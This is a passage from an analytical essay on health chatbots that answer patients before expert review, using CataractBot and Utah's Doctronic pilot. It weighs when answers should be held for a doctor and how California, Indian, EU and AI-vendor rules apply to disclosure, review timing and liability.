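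After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefits yet. Doctronic had rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most. The state's medical board had wanted the program suspended, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That defence is fair for the first phase but doesn't apply to the later ones.

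The thresholds can't rule out rare errors. If physicians find no serious mistakes in 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, with 95% confidence, or about 0.24% if they find none in 1,250. One of Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. If 20,000 patients each had one renewal, a rate of 0.24% would mean 48 serious mistakes, and physicians checking 5–10% of renewals would see between two and five of them. The review plan also sets no level of agreement that the AI must reach before it moves to the next phase.

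Three new pilots from other companies could also eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

This approach would be harder to use with a hospital chatbot, because its users can ask anything. Doctors who have checked 250 answers about hair-washing know very little about how well the chatbot answers questions about eye drops. Counting the checked answers separately for each topic would be safer, so that hair-washing could move to a sampled audit while eye drops stayed under full review. The count should start again after a change of model or a major change to the documents.

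### A rule for deciding

All of these designs trade the risk of a wrong answer against the cost of having none. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *a* the chance that the user acts before the review, and *H* the harm of following a wrong answer. Sending the answer first then adds an average harm of *p* × *a* × *H*. If *W* is the cost of waiting, including anything unwise the patient does without an answer, the hospital should hold the answer when

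*p* × *a* × *H* > *W*

This assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake. Suppose instead that the reviewer catches a share *c* of them. If the hospital sends a wrong answer first, it does harm when the user acts early or the reviewer misses the mistake, which has a chance of *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*). If the hospital holds it, it does harm only when the reviewer misses the mistake, a chance of 1 − *c*. The difference is *ac*, so the rule becomes

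*p* × *a* × *c* × *H* > *W*

A reviewer who catches only half of the mistakes therefore makes holding half as useful, while the patient waits just as long.

For ordinary questions, the rule can be put in terms of time. Let *R* be the average review time and *A* the average time until the user acts. In the simple model of the review gap, *a* = *R* ÷ (*R* + *A*). If each minute of waiting costs the patient the same amount, *w*, then *W* = *wR*. Assuming a perfect reviewer again, *R* cancels from both sides, and the hospital should hold the answer when

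*H* ÷ *w* > (*R* + *A*) ÷ *p*

The left side is the amount of waiting that would be as bad for the patient as following the wrong answer. The table shows how large this amount has to be if one answer in ten is wrong, as in CataractBot's longer trial.

| Average time until the user acts | Hold if a mistake is worse than this much waiting (15-minute reviews) | Hold if a mistake is worse than this much waiting (160-minute reviews) |
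|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4 hours | 28 hours |
| 2 hours | 23 hours | 47 hours |
| 1 day | 10 days | 11 days |

Holding an answer for review makes more sense when reviewers are fast, because the patient loses little by waiting. A hospital with doctors on call for messages, like Mo's, should hold more answers than one whose surgeons are in the operating theatre. Holding is less worthwhile when patients are slow to act on an answer, since a correction will usually reach them before they do.

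### Three questions

A patient might ask after surgery whether they can eat oily food. If patients act on such questions after two hours on average, CataractBot should hold the answer only if a mistake would be worse than 47 hours of waiting. The doctor in the longer trial was worried about coughing, which could strain the eye. For most patients, a small risk of coughing is probably not worse than that wait, so the chatbot should answer immediately and let the doctor correct it later. A question about eating before surgery is different, because breaking a fast could delay the operation or make the anaesthetic riskier.

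The second patient has eye drops due in two hours and asks whether they go in one eye or both. Waiting does little harm until the dose is due, but much more after that. At CataractBot's usual speed, the patient has at least an even chance of having to decide alone.

Patients who must decide before an expert reviews the answer will follow the chatbot's answer if they have it and guess if they don't. The chance of having to decide and the harm of a mistake are the same either way, so holding the answer helps only if patients guess right more often than the chatbot does. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time would do better than patients guessing at random, but perhaps not better than patients who can check their prescription. CataractBot doesn't have access to that prescription, so its error rate on this question could be well above 10%.

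The chatbot can do better than either option by immediately sending the prewritten instruction to follow the prescription or phone the hospital. It should also treat the question as having a deadline and pass it to a second doctor after perhaps 20 minutes instead of three hours, so that the doctor's answer could still arrive before the dose.

The third patient writes that they have suddenly lost vision in the eye. This can be a sign of an infection inside the eye or a detached retina, and either can cause permanent blindness if treated too late. Under the rule, the language model's answer clearly should not be sent without review, because false reassurance could lead the patient to delay treatment. But holding the answer for review could also delay treatment, especially overnight.

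A surgeon can't find the cause of sudden vision loss by reading a message. Someone has to examine the eye, so a faster queue would not solve the problem. The right advice is the same whatever the cause, so an expert has nothing to verify before the patient gets it. The chatbot should reply at once with fixed wording, such as: "Sudden loss of vision can be an emergency. Phone the hospital now. If nobody answers, go to the nearest emergency department. Do not wait for a reply here." It should also alert the doctor on call, preferably with a phone call.

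This only works if the software recognizes the emergency. Suppose that 20 out of 10,000 questions describe one, and that a filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would catch 19 emergencies and raise about 200 false alarms. Sankara's three hospitals took at least nine months to receive 10,000 questions, so the filter would flag less than one question a day on average. That is little extra work for saving someone's sight, and a nurse could settle many of the false alarms by phone.

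The filter would still miss one emergency, perhaps because the patient wrote only that the eye "feels dark". That patient would get an ordinary answer and be placed in the ordinary queue. The hospital should also explain the danger signs when patients sign up and include the emergency number with every answer about symptoms after surgery.

### The missing trial

The rule helps organize the decision but doesn't include the numbers needed to make it. We still lack a trial of the comparison that Ramjee and colleagues proposed, between instant answers with later review and verified answers only. Neither of CataractBot's trials had a group that received only verified answers. In the g-AMIE study, no group received advice before a physician approved it, and in the first phase of Utah's pilot, a licensed practitioner had to authorize every renewal.

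Such a trial would randomly assign whole families to one design or the other, because patients and their attendants share what they learn. A researcher would phone each family the next day to ask what they had done and when, and a doctor who did not know which design they had used would judge whether their actions were risky. The researcher would need to ask the families that had to wait the same questions, since they may have followed bad advice from Google or a neighbour.

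The trial would need about 430 families in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 10% of families in one group and 5% in the other did something risky. CataractBot reached more than 3,000 patients in nine to twelve months, so three hospitals could probably recruit enough families in a few months. The trial would be too small to show whether either design causes more serious injuries, because detecting a difference between two injuries per 1,000 families and one per 1,000 would take about 23,500 families in each group.

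The researchers should not require doctors to review at the same speed in both groups, because doctors may reply sooner when they know a patient has no answer, and that would be a real advantage of holding answers. The researchers should exclude questions about danger signs from the comparison and give patients who ask them the same immediate instruction to seek care in both groups.

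## What do law and platform rules require of an unreviewed answer?

Since January 2025, California hospitals that use AI to write to patients about their health have had to disclose this, unless a licensed professional has read the message. The rule is hard to apply to post-delivery review, because a patient may receive an unreviewed answer at 9 am that a surgeon has read by noon.

### California's disclaimer

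The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages containing "patient clinical information". The term means information about a patient's health status and excludes administrative matters such as scheduling and billing. The bill does not list technology companies that offer health chatbots directly to the public.

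An answer about when to arrive at the hospital would therefore need no disclaimer, while an answer about a patient's eye drops would. An answer about when a patient can wash their hair is harder to classify. A hospital could argue that "wait two weeks" is a fact about cataract surgery and not about anyone's health status. But the patient is asking because of their own operation, so including the disclaimer would be safer.

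A covered message must tell the patient that generative AI produced it and give clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and throughout a continuous chat. In an audio message, the patient must hear it at the start and the end.

CataractBot's question mark would not satisfy California law, because it doesn't show the patient that AI wrote the answer or how to reach a person. A label that begins "A computer wrote this answer" comes closer, but it should name AI and include a telephone number.

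### Does a review three hours later count?

AB 3030's disclaimer rule does not apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law sets no deadline for this review, which matters if a chatbot answers a question about eye drops at 9 am without a disclaimer and a surgeon approves the answer at noon.

The hospital could argue that it complied, since a surgeon did read and review the message. The California Legislature did not specify that the review must happen before the message is sent.

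The argument against the hospital seems stronger. AB 3030 requires the hospital to ensure that the message includes the disclaimer, but at 9 am it sent a message that had no disclaimer and that no provider had read. If a later review could excuse this, nobody could tell at 9 am whether the hospital was obeying the law. Some reviews never happen, and even when one does, the patient has gone without the warning during the only hours when it was useful.

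Commentary on AB 3030 does not settle whether review must happen before the patient receives the message. Chambers' *Healthcare & AI 2025* (2025), a legal guide, describes an exempt message as one that a provider has "subsequently read and reviewed", which could mean after the AI wrote it or after the patient received it. The guide also describes a duty to document the review, but AB 3030 does not include one. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, gives the example of drafts that clinicians approve before sending.

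A hospital can avoid the problem by including the one- or two-sentence disclaimer in the first answer and leaving it out of the approved version.

However, a green tick would not always be enough to remove the disclaimer. The table applies AB 3030 to the messages CataractBot sends, and its right-hand column is an unofficial interpretation of the law.

| Message | Who has read it | Disclaimer needed in California? |
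|---|---|---|
| First answer to a medical question | Nobody | Yes |
| The same answer after a doctor taps Yes | A doctor | Probably not |
| New answer that the model writes from a doctor's correction | Nobody (the doctor saw only the first answer) | Yes |
| Medical answer that a patient coordinator approves | The coordinator | Yes, unless the coordinator has a health care license |
| Machine translation of an approved English answer | A doctor, but only in English | Unclear |
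| Answer about an appointment time | Anyone or nobody | No |

Even corrected answers are not exempt, because no provider has read the final wording. Patients have good reason to trust these answers most, since a doctor has just supplied the right advice. Sending the doctor a copy would make the message exempt only if the doctor read it.

### Can a chatbot imply that a doctor is answering?

A second California law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), prohibits AI systems from using any "term, letter, or phrase" implying that a licensed human is providing their advice. The ban has been in force since January 2026 and covers both advertising and the way the system works. Each use is a separate violation. If a California hospital had sent the 1,150 medical answers from CataractBot's longer trial with "Advice from your doctor" above each one, it could have committed 1,150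 violations.

The ban covers the words that accompany a tick, but the tick itself may fall outside it because it is not a term, letter or phrase in the ordinary sense. "A doctor has checked this AI-written answer" is accurate once a doctor has tapped Yes. "Verified by your doctor" is riskier, because the person who tapped Yes may have been a coordinator or a second doctor who has never met the patient. The software records who responded, so it could easily display the right wording.

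Introducing a corrected answer with "Your doctor writes" would be wrong, since the doctor wrote only a rough note. The wording "AI wrote this answer from your doctor's correction" is less elegant but accurate.

Some users will address a chatbot as "Doctor" however it is labeled, as they did in CataractBot's pilot. A chatbot that answered such messages as if it were a doctor could break AB 489, although the law doesn't make a hospital responsible for what its patients type. A reply to "Doctor, can I wash my hair?" could begin by explaining that the patient is writing to an AI system.

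Regulators may expect more than the statute requires. AB 489 contains no duty to check AI output, but the California Board of Psychology warns psychologists in its advisory *Health Advice from Artificial Intelligence* that failing to check it could expose them to allegations of negligence. The board also tells them to identify AI-generated content clearly, including chat replies, and not to let anyone attribute it to them. The advisory applies only to the board's licensees, so it would not bind an eye surgeon, but it shows how a licensing board might judge a doctor who left answers unread.

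### When does an answer become medical practice?

Only a licensed human may practice medicine in California, and AI may not diagnose or treat a patient, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). Doctors may use AI as a tool. They may also treat patients through messages they answer later, if this meets the standard of care. That standard is the skill and care a reasonably careful doctor would use in the same situation. A doctor's later reply does not permit a chatbot to practice medicine in the meantime.

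A new law, AB 1979, deals with this more directly. The governor signed it on September 30, 2026, and California laws normally take effect the following January. An earlier draft, from April, could have ended post-delivery review for many questions. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that this draft would have required health providers to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the output of a clinical decision support system. The draft counted educating patients about their health problems, even after they had gone home, as a clinical decision. Giving a patient an unverified answer about hair-washing after surgery would probably have broken that rule.

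Opponents argued that the bill was too rigid and did not distinguish AI that informs decisions from AI that replaces them. According to the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), legislators in July deleted the ban on decisions based solely on AI and the wording about professionals "reviewing and approving" them.

The signed text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) bars hospitals from using AI to "independently perform" a clinical function that legally requires a license. The law exempts automated communication that involves no professional judgment, such as helping patients find information they requested.

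That exemption probably covers repeating the hospital's own instructions on hair-washing, but probably not telling a particular patient to stop their eye drops because the eye has turned red. The hospital would have difficulty arguing that a doctor's planned review kept the AI from acting independently if the patient stopped the drops at 9:30 and the doctor read the answer at noon. A California hospital would be in a much stronger legal position if it sent general information at once and held any answer that required judgment about an individual for review.

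California's AB 1979 requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to preserve doctors' independent judgment, but it does not require a doctor to approve every answer. The Governor's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) made a stronger claim, announcing the new health care protections under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call".

### What about India?

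CataractBot runs in India, where the closest national rule is older and in some ways stricter. The Telemedicine Practice Guidelines, which India's medical regulator issued in March 2020, bar AI platforms from counselling patients or prescribing medicines. AI may assist a registered doctor, but the doctor has to deliver the final counselling or prescription directly to the patient.

Much depends on what counts as counselling. The guidelines treat counselling as specific advice to a patient, such as food restrictions, and health education as general messages about topics such as diet and exercise. The question about oily food in CataractBot's longer trial looks very much like a request for counselling, and the chatbot answered it before any doctor did.

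Later review does not clearly solve this. Even the corrected answer came from the chatbot, so a strict regulator could say the doctor never counselled the patient directly.

Sankara could reasonably argue in its defense that the chatbot was a searchable version of the hospital's leaflets, since its doctors had already seen these patients in person and hospital staff had approved the documents behind the answers. That defense is good for a general question about head baths but weaker when the user mentions a patient's diabetes and asks what to do.

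India's National Medical Commission issued new conduct rules, including telemedicine guidelines, in August 2023, but suspended them within weeks and reinstated the earlier rules. The 2020 text predates ChatGPT, so a hospital planning a chatbot now should check for later changes.

### Europe and the US device rules

The European Union's AI Act is clearer than AB 3030 about timing. People must be told that they are dealing with an AI system no later than their first interaction with it, unless this is obvious. The duty was due to apply from August 2026. A doctor's approval three hours later cannot satisfy it, because the patient has already interacted with the AI. Some CataractBot users addressed it as "Doctor", which suggests that a hospital should not assume it is obvious to patients that they are dealing with an AI.

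The Act's exception for human review belongs to a separate rule on AI-generated text published to inform the public, so it would not cover a private answer about eye drops.

In the United States, the timing of expert review can affect whether software counts as a medical device. Federal law excludes some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, provided they can independently examine the reasons for a recommendation and do not have to rely mainly on it. Software that sends a draft to the surgeon first may qualify for this exclusion, but software that sends treatment advice straight to the patient does not, even if the surgeon gets a copy at the same time.

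A health chatbot isn't automatically a medical device. Software that only provides general education, such as a leaflet on preparing for surgery, normally falls outside the definition. A chatbot is more likely to fall within it as its answers become more specific to one patient's diagnosis or treatment.

### Do OpenAI and Anthropic allow it?

AI companies also set conditions in their contracts, and a hospital that breaks them could lose access to the model. Sachdeva and colleagues write that OpenAI and Anthropic both bar tailored medical advice "without review by a qualified professional", and that researchers created BYOeB, the platform behind CataractBot, partly to comply. But the two companies' rules differ in a way that matters for review after delivery.

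OpenAI's rules have changed at least twice since CataractBot's pilot began in November 2023. At that time, the company prohibited using its models to tell people whether they had a health condition or how to treat one. In January 2024, it replaced this with a ban on tailored medical advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it and the AI's role and limitations were disclosed. Since October 2025, the policy has required "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional for advice that needs a license.

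The 2024 rule has the same ambiguity as AB 3030. A doctor reviews CataractBot's answers, but only after the chatbot has sent them to the patient. Answers that no doctor ever reviewed would break the rule on any reading, if they counted as tailored advice.

Many of CataractBot's answers may not have been tailored at all, because it had no access to patients' records and could only repeat general advice from the hospital's documents. That is a better defense than the later review, but it doesn't work for every question. One attendant in the longer trial asked, "If patient is diabetic, what are the precautions we need to take?", and a useful answer would have to be at least partly tailored.

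OpenAI's newer wording is easier to satisfy. Doctors approved CataractBot's source documents and received every medical answer, which could reasonably count as appropriate involvement even when they replied late.

Anthropic's policy is much less favorable to unreviewed answers. The version that took effect in September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review health care advice before its "dissemination or finalization". Sending an answer to a patient is dissemination in any normal sense of the word, even if a hospital could argue that the answer isn't final until the doctor confirms it. CataractBot ran on GPT-4, so Anthropic's policy did not govern it. If a hospital built the same chatbot on Claude, it would probably have to hold individual medical advice for review, though it could still send general information immediately.

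The compliance claim is therefore plausible for OpenAI's rules, especially as currently worded, but doubtful for Anthropic's. Companies can change these policies at short notice, so a hospital should check them each time before switching models.

### Who is responsible if a patient acts first?

None of these rules settles who pays when an unverified answer injures someone. Suppose an attendant asks at 9 am whether a patient who should be fasting can have breakfast. The chatbot wrongly says yes, and the patient eats at 9:30. The surgeon doesn't see the question until noon, after the meal has made the anaesthetic more dangerous.

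GovBuddy's *AB 2575* summarizes existing California law, under which a hospital or other defendant that developed, modified or used AI cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The patient would still have to prove the rest of the case, including that someone failed to take ordinary care.

The hospital might instead blame the surgeon for not correcting the answer. A bill, AB 2575, would have limited this argument. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the bill would have barred a company or hospital from claiming that a health worker's failure to override the AI was a "superseding cause", meaning a later event that ends the responsibility of whoever made the first mistake. The company or hospital could still have argued that the worker shared the blame.

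The bill's author said that health workers face pressure to defer to AI and then risk being blamed when it fails. A coalition of health care and business groups replied that the bill would create perverse liability incentives. The governor vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. Hospitals can therefore still try the argument, but a court might not accept it.

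In the breakfast example, it looks weak. The surgeon could not override an answer they had not seen, and the hospital knew when it chose this design that surgeons often spend hours in the operating theatre. The late correction did not cause the harm either, because the patient ate long before a typical review would have arrived. The patient's best claim would be about the decision to send the answer without review.

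The case is different if the correction never arrives. Suppose the chatbot tells a patient they can wash their hair after 10 days, and the surgeon taps No on the first day but never types a correction. The patient sees a red cross and a message to wait, hears nothing more, washes their hair on the tenth day and gets an infection. The hospital had nine days to prevent this, and its records show that a doctor had rejected the advice.

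Even then, the patient might not win. They would have to show that washing their hair caused the infection. The hospital could also point out that another of its doctors had approved 10 days, so the original advice may not have been negligent.

A clear label could help the hospital's defense. If the first answer included the words "Do not wash your hair before a doctor replies", a court might hold a patient who ignored them partly responsible. A question mark would be much weaker evidence that the hospital had warned the patient. Even with a clear label, the hospital would have to explain why it offered instant answers that it expected patients not to use.

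The individual doctor's position is uncertain too. An operating surgeon already has a duty to the patient, and a reminder on the surgeon's phone makes it harder for them to claim they didn't know about the question. A second doctor who has never met the patient may have a lesser duty, at least until that doctor responds. A hospital should put in writing who is responsible for an answer at each stage, including after escalation, so that doctors know before they agree to take part.

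Indian law, not California's, would govern a claim against Sankara. India's Supreme Court held in 1995 that paid medical care is a service under consumer protection law, so patients can bring negligence claims before consumer commissions as well as ordinary courts. A commission would probably consider the same questions about what the hospital sent, when a doctor read it and what the patient had done by then. It could use the chatbot's message logs to answer the first two.
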